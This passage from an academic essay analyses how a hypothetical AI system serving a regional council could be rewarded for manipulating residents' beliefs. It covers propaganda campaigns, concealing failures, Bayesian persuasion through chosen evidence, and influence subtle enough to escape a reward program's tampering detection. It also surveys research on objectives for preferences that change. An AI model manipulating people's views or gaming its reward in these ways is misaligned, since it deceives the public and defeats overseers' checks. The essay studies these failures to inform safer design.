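Another objection is that the principle is hard to apply. Glen Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, takes Williams to be asking whether the ruled would still accept their rulers if they weren't subject to force. Newey thinks this question often has no clear answer. If the state indoctrinated a citizen when she was young, her life could have gone many ways without the indoctrination. In some she rejects the state, and in others she accepts it anyway. Newey expects people to choose between these possibilities according to the political position they already hold.

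Newey also points out that schools teach Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, to pupils who have to attend. The compulsion doesn't make the law false or the pupils wrong to believe it. So it isn't obvious why schooling should invalidate their acceptance of a government.

### The council's survey and Bayes' rule

Probability offers a way to make the discount precise. Instead of asking whether power had any part in producing acceptance, the designers can ask how much more likely that acceptance would be if the council were legitimate than if it were not. ("Legitimate" here means that the council meets the further condition, whatever it is.)

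Teaching Boyle's law passes this test. Schools would presumably have stopped teaching the law if experiments had refuted it, so pupils' belief in it is some evidence that it is true, even though they had no choice about the lesson. The clean water also passes, because a council that governed badly would have been less likely to repair the water main. Bulletins that praise the council however it governs fail the test.

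Let L mean that the council is legitimate and M that a majority of residents accept it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of L after the survey has found a majority:

$$P(L \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid L)\,P(L)}{P(M \mid L)\,P(L) + P(M \mid \text{not } L)\,P(\text{not } L)}$$

Suppose the system initially gives the council a 0.5 probability of being legitimate, and that a majority would accept a legitimate council with probability 0.8 and an illegitimate one with probability 0.3. If the survey finds that a majority accepts the council, the system's probability that it is legitimate rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15), or about 0.73. If not, that probability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.35), or about 0.22.

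Now suppose the system runs a publicity campaign so effective that a majority accepts the council with probability 0.95 whether or not it is legitimate. By Bayes' rule, the survey result then leaves the belief that the council is legitimate at 0.5. If a weaker campaign produces a majority with probability 0.9 for a legitimate council and 0.6 for an illegitimate one, the survey still provides some evidence.

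| | Chance of a majority | Belief after a majority | Belief after no majority | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Weak campaign | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Strong campaign | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Discounted acceptance is not evidence against the council. After the strong campaign, the system still gives the council an even chance of being legitimate, as it did at the start. Rossi similarly says of his filter that showing a story comes from a suspect source removes one reason to support an institution but implies nothing directly about the institution.

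The last column is the same in every row because a system that reasons correctly can't expect to change its mind in a particular direction. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it would already have reason to be more confident today. Armstrong and colleagues prove the corresponding result for an agent that learns its reward function by an unriggable process. They show that the average of its possible reward functions forms a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present one.

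If the system's score is its own probability that the council is legitimate, it gains nothing on average by campaigning. Reform can still raise the score, because it may change whether the council is actually legitimate. If running the services better raised the chance that the council meets the condition from 0.5 to 0.7, the average probability the system assigns would also rise to 0.7. The objective would then favour governing well over publicity, without anyone having to protect particular beliefs.

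A system that uses its belief to make decisions also has something to lose by campaigning, because campaigning destroys information it needs. Suppose collecting a new levy is worth 1 if the council is legitimate and −1 if it isn't. Without a campaign, the system collects the levy only if the survey shows a majority, which is worth 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 on average. After the strong campaign, it is left with even odds that the council is legitimate, so collecting the levy is worth 0 on average.

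Someone has to estimate the figures 0.8 and 0.3 used in the calculation. To estimate how often people accept illegitimate authorities, researchers would need a set of authorities whose legitimacy they had judged without relying on acceptance. Newey's worry applies here too, because the council's supporters will probably say that few people would accept a bad council, and its opponents will say that many would.

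### When the system misjudges its own influence

Even with the right figures, the protection disappears if the system underestimates its influence. Suppose it runs the strong campaign but believes that campaigns have no effect. It sees a majority with probability 0.95 and treats this as ordinary evidence, so its belief rises to 0.73. If it sees no majority, its belief falls to 0.22. Its average belief after campaigning is 0.95 × 0.73 + 0.05 × 0.22, or about 0.70 instead of 0.5. If it mistook the strong campaign for a weak one, the average would still be 0.58.

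This mistake would be easy to make, because opinion in the region changes for many reasons and nobody can observe what residents would have thought without the campaign. If the designers reward the system according to its own stated belief, training may encourage the mistake. A version that underrates its influence reports a stronger belief after campaigning, so it earns more reward than a version that judges its influence correctly.

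It is also harmful for an AI to overestimate its influence on what people believe. If residents came to accept an elected assembly for their own reasons, but the AI credited the change to its own bulletins, it would dismiss their acceptance and keep obeying the council.

### When somebody else computes the reward

The system may understand its influence perfectly and still gain by campaigning if a separate program sets its reward. Suppose the polling office's program applies Bayes' rule with the original figures, 0.8 and 0.3, to whatever the survey finds. After the strong campaign, the system correctly treats a majority as no evidence and keeps its own belief at 0.5. The program doesn't account for the campaign or use the system's belief, so it awards about 0.70 on average.

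The designers could make the program discount acceptance whenever it detects a campaign. The system would then get the most reward through influence that the program doesn't detect, such as small changes in how the system answers residents' questions. The agent that Uesato and colleagues penalised for detected tampering did much the same, moving each block a little at a time. So the discount has to come from somebody who knows at least as much about the system's actions as the system does.

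### Winning permission with truthful evidence

A threshold can reward influence even if everybody reasons correctly and nobody lies. Economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this problem in 2011 as "Bayesian persuasion". In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction from a judge who starts out 30% sure that the defendant is guilty and convicts if she is at least 50% sure. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report its result honestly. By choosing well, the prosecutor can win a conviction 60% of the time, even though the judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty.

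Suppose an official lets the council's system collect the levy only if she is at least 70% sure that the council is legitimate. She starts at 50%. If she relies on the plain survey, finding that a majority accept the council raises her confidence to 73%, so the system gets permission with probability 0.55.

The system can do better if it is allowed to choose the evidence. It could commission an audit with a pass mark low enough that every legitimate council would pass, along with three in seven illegitimate ones. The council passes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 3/7, or about 0.71. The official knows the pass mark and reasons correctly, so after a pass she is exactly 70% sure that the council is legitimate, and she gives permission. After a fail she is certain that it is illegitimate.

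Choosing different evidence can't make the official give permission more often than this. Her belief must average 0.5, and she gives permission only when it is at least 0.7. If she gives permission with probability p, then 0.7p can't exceed 0.5, so p is at most 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

The audit leaves the official's average belief unchanged, just as the campaign left the system's unchanged. It benefits the system because it leaves her either at 70%, just confident enough to give permission, or at 0%. The plain survey sometimes took her to 73%, which is more than she needed, and sometimes left her at 22%, so she would turn down a legitimate council one time in five. An illegitimate council gets permission in 21% of all cases with the audit, compared with 15% with the survey.

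The designers can limit this by letting the official choose the evidence herself. If she could find out the truth, the system would win permission with probability 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would lower the system's highest possible chance of winning permission to 0.56, but the plain survey would then never be strong enough to win it. Kamenica and Gentzkow's result assumes that the persuader can't hide an unwelcome result. A system that could hide failed audits from the official would win permission even more often, but it would be deceiving her.

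### Which kinds of influence are acceptable

The audit doesn't mislead anyone about its findings, so a rule against lying wouldn't prevent it. To decide whether such methods are acceptable, designers need an account of which influences on belief are legitimate.

Rubel and colleagues ask whether people formed their beliefs autonomously. They argue that a citizen's agreement can justify a government's actions only if she is competent to judge the matter, her reasoning is her own on reflection, and she is independent enough of other people's control. They discuss Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used data from up to 87 million Facebook users to aim advertisements at voters during the 2016 American presidential campaign. About 270,000 people had downloaded the app that collected the data, and the rest were their Facebook friends. The advertisements were hard for anyone but their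 targets to see. A former employee, Christopher Wylie, described messages designed to make African American voters less motivated to vote. Rubel and colleagues argue that such systems can disrupt how citizens come to support or reject what a government does, but they don't judge whether particular governments or policies were illegitimate as a result, because they think legitimacy comes in degrees and depends on too much else.

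Some AI alignment researchers apply a similar idea to what an AI system should believe. Suppose the council's system adopts today whatever view it expects its engineers to train into it tomorrow. The system is then easy to correct, because it will stop a project now if it expects them to want it stopped later. But if it can talk the engineers into approving the project, it will foresee their approval and count that as a correction too. The researchers propose that the system defer only to conclusions it expects people to reach by sound means, and disregard those that would come from manipulation or from seizing control of its training. The system would have to learn from people what counts as sound. The researchers hope that a system with a roughly correct idea of soundness would help people improve that idea. But an idea that rules out most ways of manipulating people and misses a few could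 still allow a catastrophe.

In her 2023 essays on what she calls the value change problem, Nora Ammann judges a change in a person's values by whether the process behind it respected their capacity for self-determination. She warns that AI systems could cause illegitimate changes and could also prevent legitimate ones. Freezing residents' standard for years would avoid the first danger but run into the second, because the council would still be judged by views that residents had outgrown.

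Designers can also prohibit manipulation with a constraint, which removes certain actions from the system's choices however high they would score. If the designers ruled out concealing failures, altering the survey and persuading people to expect less, reform would have the highest remaining score, at 0.6. Such a rule is hard to write. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the distortion leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A bulletin that hides waiting times is deceptive. It is less clear that a resident who accepts the council because of it has made a decision in the sense of the law, or suffered significant harm. Applying the law also requires knowing what people would otherwise have done, and Newey thinks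 such questions often have no clear answer.

### The judgements behind each test

Each of these tests requires a contested value judgement, such as how independent a citizen must be for her agreement to count or which harms are significant. But one reason to use a survey was so that designers wouldn't have to impose their own theory of rightful rule. If they need a theory of legitimate influence instead, they may not have gained anything.

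One reply is that people who disagree about rightful rule can still agree on much of what makes acceptance good or bad evidence. A follower of Locke and a follower of Hobbes will disagree about whether an unelected council may govern, but both can see that a survey is worthless if the system has altered the answers. Newey himself allows that deception, drugs and brute force are easy to recognise as ways of extracting assent. Rossi goes further, arguing that standards for good evidence, though not free of politics, are much less political than standards of right and wrong, because morality mainly serves to regulate behaviour.

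Sleat (2025) shares Rossi's suspicion of self-serving power but does not accept this. *Against Realist Ideology Critique* argues that trying to do political theory without morality is a mistake, and that we should instead use values suited to politics. If he is right, a designer who decides which acceptance to discount is making a moral choice, even if she presents it as a correction for unreliable evidence.

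The reply works for altered surveys and invented statistics. It is weaker for the stories about regions where government has collapsed, because those stories may all be true. A designer applying Rubel and colleagues' test would ask whether readers could still reflect on what they wanted from a government. If she used Bayes' rule, she would ask whether the system would have published the same stories if the council had been governing badly, and it probably would have. That is a reason to discount the acceptance the stories produced, but it doesn't show that the system should have kept them from residents, who may want to know what happened in neighboring regions.

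The designers could leave such cases to a review panel instead of writing a complete rule in advance, but they would still have to decide who appoints the panel. If the council does, it would in effect be judging itself, like the scholar who referees her own paper.

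## Whether any set of beliefs is a neutral standard

Whoever appoints the panel, its members must decide which of the residents' judgements of the council to protect. Residents may judge it one way before a campaign and another way afterwards, and they might have reached a third judgement if they had never read the system's announcements. The repaired objectives also require this choice. A frozen-belief objective uses what residents thought in the past, and a counterfactual one uses what they would think if the system had left them alone. If one of these sets of beliefs were neutral, designers could build it into an objective without taking sides on who deserves to govern.

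Carroll and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to compare the options. They used the model with Bob and the conspiracy theories to examine eight objectives and found drawbacks in all of them.

### Eight objectives for a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues model a person whose reward function can change. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

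Bob's situation is ambiguous in this sense. His original reward function implies that the system should never show him conspiracy theories, even after he has come to believe them, while the one he has after his conversion implies that it should always show them, even if he has stopped believing them.

An objective resolves the ambiguity by specifying which reward functions count. Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy under each objective in five small examples, including Bob's. In another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. In a third, a user eagerly clicks on clickbait and then loses trust in the recommendations.

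| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts Bob if the system plans at least three steps ahead |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even if the system plans only one step ahead |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Holds people to old views, or pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had at each moment without the system | Pushes Derek into poetry, and ignores any better judgement the system helped the person reach |
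| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how it develops | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Serves clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still push the person away from it |
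| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Three of these already came up with the council. The survey reward is a real-time reward, freezing the standard gives an initial reward, and using the counterfactual standard gives a natural shifts reward. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then get a higher rating by flattering the rater or hiding information from her. They caution that these matches depend on simplifying assumptions.

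The real-time reward can favor the wrong action even when the person's reward functions agree on which action is better. In one example, the person rates inaction 5 and influence 0 before the system has influenced her, and 25 and 20 afterwards. She prefers inaction either way, but the system influences her because her ratings are higher afterwards. The survey reward has the same flaw. When judged by how the council actually governs, reform scores 0.1 higher than persuading people to expect less, whether residents' standard is 0.4 or 0.15. Yet the survey reward is 0.75 for persuasion and 0.6 for reform.

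### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues show that an objective based on a person's initial preferences can lead the system to preserve those preferences. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences, the best policy under that objective is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later happens to return to the outlook he had before he believed them, the best policy is to convert him again. The paper calls this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because he will keep saying he wants more conspiracy theories as long as the system keeps him converted.

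A variant of the computer game Overcooked shows how a system might prevent a change of mind. A player and a robot cook soup together, and the player can either put onions into pots or deliver plates. The researchers assume that doing a task makes the player like it more. Suppose she initially cares only about delivering plates. Under the initial reward, the robot has reason to stop her from handling onions, even where handling them would raise the team's score, because she might enjoy it and start delivering fewer plates. The path-specific objective would remove this particular reason, since it also predicts the player's behaviour from her original tastes.

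Scoring the assistant by Derek's present ambition would not help him, because the assistant would have reason to push him into poetry and keep him there, although as a poet he would score every step at −10. The assistant gains nothing from his unhappiness, which is a side effect of giving him what he wanted. An objective that uses his undisturbed preferences recommends the same thing, because without the assistant he would have kept his ambition and never acted on it. If his preferences were recorded again at each step, the assistant would stop once he was unhappy, but it would still push him to start.

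Some readers will side with the ambitious Derek, who wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness. Carroll and colleagues call the assistant's behaviour undesirable, but they say this is their own value judgement and that readers may object.

The council's system could end up in a similar position. Residents might want an end to smuggling above everything else and say they would accept checkpoints to get it. After a year of queuing, most might want the checkpoints gone. A system scored by what residents originally wanted would keep building them.

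### How far ahead the system plans

Since much of this influence is rewarded only later, designers might try to prevent it by making the system plan less far ahead. Carroll and colleagues identify three conflicting effects of the planning horizon.

The first favours short horizons, because a system trained to plan five steps ahead can't discover a kind of influence that takes ten.

Even a system that can influence people may earn less reward by doing so if the horizon is short. Converting Bob takes one step. Over two steps, converting him earns −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone earns 20, because the original Bob gives 10 points for each step without conspiracy theories. Over three steps, converting him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a simplified case in which the person has two possible reward functions and can't return to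 the first after the system has influenced her. If the best average reward per step after the influence is higher than the best average without it, influence is optimal for any sufficiently long horizon.

Suppose the council runs a campaign to lower expectations that takes staff away from services for three months. Acceptance is 0.3 in each of those months and 0.75 in every month afterwards. With reform, it is 0.6 every month. After nine months the monthly values add up to 5.4 in both cases, and from the tenth month on the campaign's total is higher.

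The third effect is a reason to use long horizons, because they take the later harms of influence into account. A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead serves clickbait, while one with a longer horizon accounts for users losing trust in it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

The effects can combine so that influence is worthwhile only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed example, the system can't influence the person at all if it plans one step ahead. Influence is possible at horizons of two steps or more, but worthwhile only from six to fifteen. Designers who tested the system at horizons of three and twenty would conclude that the objective was safe.

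It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Around 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video separately, based on how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues prove that if engineers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions become accurate enough, it ends up with the policy that a long-term planner would follow. A council system that looked only for the best action this month, but scored each action by predicted acceptance a year from now, would in effect plan a year ahead.

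### A scandal in the region

Residents' standard has been 0.4 so far. A newspaper then reveals that officials have been selling places on the clinic waiting list. Residents rightly conclude that they had been asking too little of the council, and their standard rises to 0.6.

The system reforms the services as before, so conduct rises to 0.5. An objective that compares actual conduct with the frozen standard scores the reform at 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. If residents see the improvement, actual acceptance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4. The frozen objective still ranks reform above inaction, so it does little harm as a reward here, but it does a good deal of harm as a threshold. If the council may collect a new levy only while the score is at least 0.5, the old standard would allow the levy even though most residents now reject the council's authority. In the pointer design, the system would keep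 obeying a council that residents had turned against. Freezing beliefs protects residents from the system's influence, but it also lets the council keep its authority after residents have learned reasons to reject it.

If the designers record the standard again each month, they will record both the 0.6 and the 0.15 that follows a month of stories about regions where government has collapsed.

The counterfactual standard depends on whether the scandal would have come out without the council's system. If journalists would have found it anyway, the counterfactual standard also rises to 0.6. If residents learned of it only because the system detected the odd pattern in clinic bookings and reported it when they asked, the counterfactual standard stays at 0.4. The objective then ignores their change of mind because the system caused it, even though the system only gave them accurate information.

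Even if the system leaves the public alone, other influences may have shaped what people believe. If the council censors the newspapers, the counterfactual standard consists of beliefs that censorship produced. Residents may also never have heard the arguments for an elected assembly, because nobody in the region could make them. Using these beliefs as the baseline treats the system's influence as suspect but not the censor's.

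The remaining option is to ask what residents would require if they knew all the facts and had considered the arguments carefully. Carroll and colleagues' table classes this as a privileged reward. They cite a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to use what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody can survey such people, so someone has to predict their answers by deciding which arguments they would find convincing. A supporter of the council and a supporter of the assembly would probably predict different answers.

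Finally, suppose the newspaper invented the story. The standard still moves from 0.4 to 0.6, and every formula above gives the same numbers, but now the old standard seems the better guide. The swimming lessons raised the same difficulty, because their numbers were identical to those for the conspiracy theories. If the system should keep Bob away from the theories but push him into swimming lessons, then any rule based only on the reward functions gets one of the two cases wrong.

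*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for systems that learn from people whose moral judgements shift over time. It argues that such a system should follow legitimate changes and might ignore others, and that telling them apart requires understanding the mechanism behind each change. A change that comes from considering all the information is a good candidate for a legitimate one. For the council, the designers would have to find out whether the bribes were real.

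A recorded standard may also not cover the questions that matter most later. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed description of values will fail to fit situations that the AI's own operation creates. For example, once millions of people use AI to write, whether a human wrote a text becomes an ethical question that hardly existed before. Residents who required honest officials before the system started work had no view on whether a program should write those officials' announcements. The paper adds that retraining on new preference data doesn't solve the problem, because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong, since residents who dislike dealing with a program can still demand that a person read their claim.

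### Requiring every evaluation to agree

Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. They point out that people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which preferences count when a person's preferences change. For example, few people object when a teacher gets a pupil to care about things she once found dull. Societies also function despite proofs that no method of combining different people's preferences meets every reasonable requirement.

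This is a good reason to expect that AI systems can often be helpful without a complete theory, but it applies less well to the council's system. A teacher influences a few dozen pupils who also have parents, friends and other teachers, so somebody who isn't under her influence can object if she oversteps. The council's system writes to everyone in the region at once, so it has influenced the same people who would have to object to its influence.

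Carroll and colleagues' own proposal tries to do without a theory by requiring agreement. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward according to the reward function for cognitive state θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. A policy qualifies only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. The ParetoUD objective then picks a qualifying policy for which no other qualifying policy is better by one reward function and at least as good by all the others.

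This works well in some cases, such as when Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but would rather have the other one than stay undecided, so the system may encourage either.

Carroll and colleagues define the test for one person, though they think their model could be extended to a society. We can apply it to the council by replacing Taylor's possible selves with every standard that residents might come to hold. The test also gives the right answer here at first. Reform passes because it scores 0.1 higher than doing nothing by every standard. Persuading people to expect less passes too, because it leaves actual conduct unchanged and so scores no worse than inaction by any standard. But reform scores higher than persuasion by every standard, so ParetoUD selects reform.

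The agreement disappears when the council has to make a trade-off. Suppose it can improve the water supply only by moving staff from the clinics. Residents who judge the council mainly by its water would gain, but those who judge it mainly by its clinics would lose, so the plan fails the test. The reverse plan fails for the same reason. Since almost every budget takes something from somebody, very little that governments do would pass. Inaction is the best policy in four of the five examples under ParetoUD, and in all five under the constrained real-time reward.

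The test would become stricter as the system became more persuasive, because it counts every reward function that some policy could bring about, including those that only propaganda would produce. If the system could convince residents that vaccination is a plot, the test would include a standard that condemns vaccination clinics. That standard could rule out the clinics on its own, even if the system never spread the claim. The designers could exclude standards that only manipulation would produce, but then they would need the theory of legitimate influence that the test was meant to replace.

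Inaction isn't neutral either, since in the council's region it leaves the censor in his job. *Constructive Alignment* uses a baseline of no intervention to limit manipulation, but acknowledges that this baseline is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. It's also unclear what inaction would mean for a system that already schedules every clinic appointment. The appointments could stop, or clerks could go back to making them by hand. Carroll and colleagues say that if no useful action passes their test, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

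### Preferences about changing one's mind

People also have preferences about how they change, which philosophers call higher-order preferences. A smoker may want to lose the desire to smoke, and a voter may want her mind changed by new evidence but not by advertising. Carroll and colleagues can't state these preferences directly in their model, but they suggest letting a reward function score the move from one cognitive state to another. A resident could then ask the system to respect a higher standard she adopted after reading about the bribes, and to disregard a lower one she adopted after reading the system's bulletins.

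*Constructive Alignment* builds its objective around five *meta-preferences*, which are limits on how a system may change people while it pursues their well-being. One is the cap on how far and how fast it may shift preferences. The others are:

- **Inner coherence.** The system should not set a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values against each other.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person should approve of what happened when she looks back on it.
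- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences should not grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** When it is unclear what she wants, the system should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement relies on the preferences a person has at the end, so it has the same weakness as the final reward. Bob approves of his conversion after he has been converted, and residents whom the system had taught to expect little would also look back with approval.

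Epistemic integrity is a more useful constraint for the council. It rules out concealing failures, which makes residents' beliefs less accurate. It might also distinguish the open account of what clinics cost from the stories about collapsed regions, which a cap on influence treats alike. The cost account makes residents' beliefs more accurate. Even though each story is true, the constraint forbids publishing the stories if they lead residents to overestimate how often governments like theirs collapse. If residents' estimates stay accurate, it allows them. The paper limits the constraint to factual error, so it can't be used to judge whether a resident who knows the facts and has grown more fearful is asking too little of her government.

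The researchers chose these limits and say that they are not uniquely correct. Designers could ask residents for their own higher-order preferences, but the system could influence those as well. For example, reading many reassuring bulletins might lead residents to think that such bulletins are an acceptable way to change their minds. Freezing the higher-order preferences would lock in any such influence that had already occurred. This problem would be smaller if people revised their views about fair persuasion more slowly than their views about governments, which seems plausible but would need testing.

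*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) focuses on whether a person can reconsider a preference rather than on what the preference is. It argues that satisfying a preference a system has induced is not the same as the flourishing that goes with a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. An AI system acting for someone could faithfully follow her stated objective while making her less able to revise it. A designer who took this view would check whether residents can still hear the council's critics and stop supporting the council, but would still have to decide how much residents must know to count as informed.

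A more radical proposal does without people's actual preferences. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, score a system by how able people are to reach a wide range of possible goals, whether or not anybody currently has them. They measure one person's power, in bits, as

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\zeta}$$

where C with the subscript g is the probability that she would attain goal g if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. The exponent ζ, for which they recommend 2, favours reliable options. Somebody who can be certain of attaining any one of four goals has 2 bits of power. Persuading residents to expect less would earn nothing under this measure unless it changed what they could achieve.

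But the measure doesn't obviously favour self-government. Take two goals, that the council stays and that an assembly replaces it, and ignore the discount. If the council rules permanently, the first goal is certain and the second impossible, so each resident has log₂(1 + 0) = 0 bits. If there is an election too close to call, in which one vote hardly matters, each goal has a probability of about 0.5, and she has log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit. On these two goals alone, she has more power without the election. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could also measure what groups can achieve together. Residents who can jointly install either government would have 1 bit, so by that measure they would have more power with the election.

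Heitzig and Potham's objective can also reward deception. They acknowledge that the system might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when these would help them reach their goals better than true beliefs would. The council's system might, for instance, falsely tell residents that nearly all their neighbours pay the levy, so that more of them pay and the water mains get repaired. They suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system predicts.

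### What evidence could settle

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designers know every reward function a person could have and how each action would change it. Real designers would have to learn this from data and would make mistakes. But the disagreement between Bob before and Bob after arises even under this assumption, so better measurement can't remove it.

Researchers could measure how often the disagreement between standards matters by recording residents' standards before the system starts, following them afterwards, and comparing them with standards in similar regions that have no such system. If the past, present and undisturbed standards ranked the council's options in the same order, a designer rewarding the system for its choices wouldn't need to pick one. The rankings always match in the simple formula, but they may differ when residents judge each service by its own standard,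 as in the example of water and clinics.

Researchers could also explain to a random half of the residents how the system changed their minds, telling them which announcements they had received and why the system had chosen those announcements. If their standards then went back to where they had been, that would be a strong reason not to count the change. If they kept their new standard, the case for respecting it would be stronger. Repeating the survey in months when nothing happened would show how much of the movement was noise.

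But suppose Bob learns exactly how the system converted him and is still glad it did. His earlier self would have been appalled. An experiment can measure both reactions, but it can't show which should decide. Similarly, a survey after the scandal can establish that 40% of residents accept the council by their new standard and that 60% would have accepted it by the old one, but it can't establish whether the council may collect the levy. That depends on which residents have the authority to refuse it.

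## Whether the repairs survive an AI that moves public opinion

Even if the designers choose a standard to protect and remove the system's incentive to change it, the system still writes announcements and answers questions every day, and residents still react to what they read. The repaired objective neither rewards nor penalizes the system when residents' standard falls. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish an agent that doesn't intend to affect a variable from one that tries to leave the variable alone.

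### Stability

Farquhar and colleagues' method therefore protects people only if the chosen variable meets their stability condition. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily for somebody who presses the right spots but stays shut if people fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They also compare it to software that makes users type out a command before it deletes their work, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop anybody who wants the work gone.

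They suggest that political beliefs may be stable in this sense, because most people can think critically and independently while influences push them in many directions. They add that political preferences already withstand competitive pressures, but they present no data for this hypothesis. They also say that stability is a matter of degree, and that a single example can show instability while stability seems hard to prove.

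Whether the hypothesis fits the council's region depends on who else informs residents. In a country with rival parties and a free press, politicians or journalists soon respond to a slanted bulletin. In the region, the same system writes the bulletins and answers residents' questions about them. If the local newspaper is weak or censored, residents have few other sources to correct a slanted bulletin.

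Unintended influence can also be quite systematic, though the puzzle box makes it look like random fumbling. Suppose the designers reward the system for shorter clinic queues, as timed by auditors, and cut every path through residents' standard. The system sends out leaflets on treating minor illnesses at home, and the queues shrink because fewer people come. The leaflets also teach residents to expect less of the clinics. The system gets no credit for that, but it keeps sending the leaflets because they shorten the queues. Farquhar and colleagues call such results "incentivized side-effects" and leave them to future work. In their example, the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise him, so a recommender that only tries to interest him radicalises him too.

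### Drift in a simulated audience

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on a simulated recommender system that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built for an earlier paper. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A neural network picks an article for each visitor and receives a reward of 1 for a click. Users who click visit more often, and seeing an article makes a user slightly more interested in that type. An ordinary recommender gradually encourages the most predictable users to visit and makes their tastes even more predictable.

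The researchers protected users' tastes but not their loyalty, because they considered it fair for a recommender to win loyalty through good service. They tried each of their three ways of filling in the protected variable: users' starting tastes, a rule for how tastes tend to change, and a simulated default recommender that chose articles at random. Across 100 runs of the simulation that differed only by chance, all three slowed the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts, though the simulated default did slightly better. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer.

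But the drift didn't stop. Even a recommender that picked every article at random, and so had no goal, changed users' tastes to some extent. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it shows people the same topics again and again. The researchers also tested an older technique that moves each recommender to a different set of users at every step. It seemed to work at first because it slowed learning, but later it made the recommenders more accurate, and tastes drifted further than before.

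The simulation does not measure how impressionable real people are, because it assumes that users come to like what they see. It does show that an objective can work as intended and still change its audience.

A system that runs public communication is in much the same position as the accurate recommender. Suppose the usual wait for a clinic appointment in the region is six weeks, and the system truthfully tells everyone who asks. Consistent answers are part of good service. They may also lead thousands of residents to think of six weeks as normal, even though nobody rewarded the system for that. Random bulletins would do harm, and silence would leave people without an answer.

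### Ten small steps

Side effects can add up without showing in any single month's score. At the start, the region's believed conduct and standard are both 0.4, and acceptance is 0.5. The designers record the standard again every month and score the system against the latest value. Each month the system's announcements happen to lower the standard by 0.02. After ten months the standard is 0.4 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, and acceptance is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7, although the council governs as it did before.

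The system never had an incentive to lower the standard, because each month's objective took that month's standard as given. If the council may collect a new levy once acceptance reaches 0.6, it gets permission after five months.

A simulated default doesn't necessarily prevent this. In Farquhar and colleagues' formula, the simulation starts from the current value of the protected variable. By the sixth month, it would start from a standard of 0.3 and project how that standard would develop if the system published only raw statistics. The earlier drop of 0.1 would count as part of the residents' own outlook. Designers can avoid this by always starting from the first month's standard, as the recommender simulation did with users' original tastes, but then they have to decide how much of the later change residents had good reasons for.

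The monthly survey wouldn't give a warning either. The drift moves acceptance by 2 percentage points a month, and two polls of 1,000 people can easily differ by 4 points by chance. After ten months, the 20-point rise would be obvious, but the survey wouldn't show what had caused it.

### Why the system's own effect is hard to measure

To correct for the system's influence, the designers need to know how much of a change it caused. As the example of the mended water main showed, beyond a single step no experiment, however large, can separate the effects the objective should count from those that pass through residents' opinions. Farquhar and colleagues base this on a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. Under that theorem, experiments cannot isolate a path-specific effect if the action changes a variable whose further effects run along both counted and excluded arrows. In the example,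 that variable is the repaired supply.

The designers therefore have to rely on a simulation, though Farquhar and colleagues note that milder assumptions may sometimes be enough to bound the effects. Experiments can check parts of the simulation, such as how people react to a repaired main. But if the designers underestimate how far announcements move opinion, the same mistake goes into the default, the score and any estimate of side effects.

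People also pass on what they hear. Suppose the council sends its bulletins to half the residents, chosen at random, and the bulletins lower the readers' standard by 0.04. The readers talk to the other residents, whose standard falls by 0.02. The survey then finds a difference of 0.02 between the two groups, and the designers conclude that the bulletins had half their true effect on readers and no effect on anybody else.

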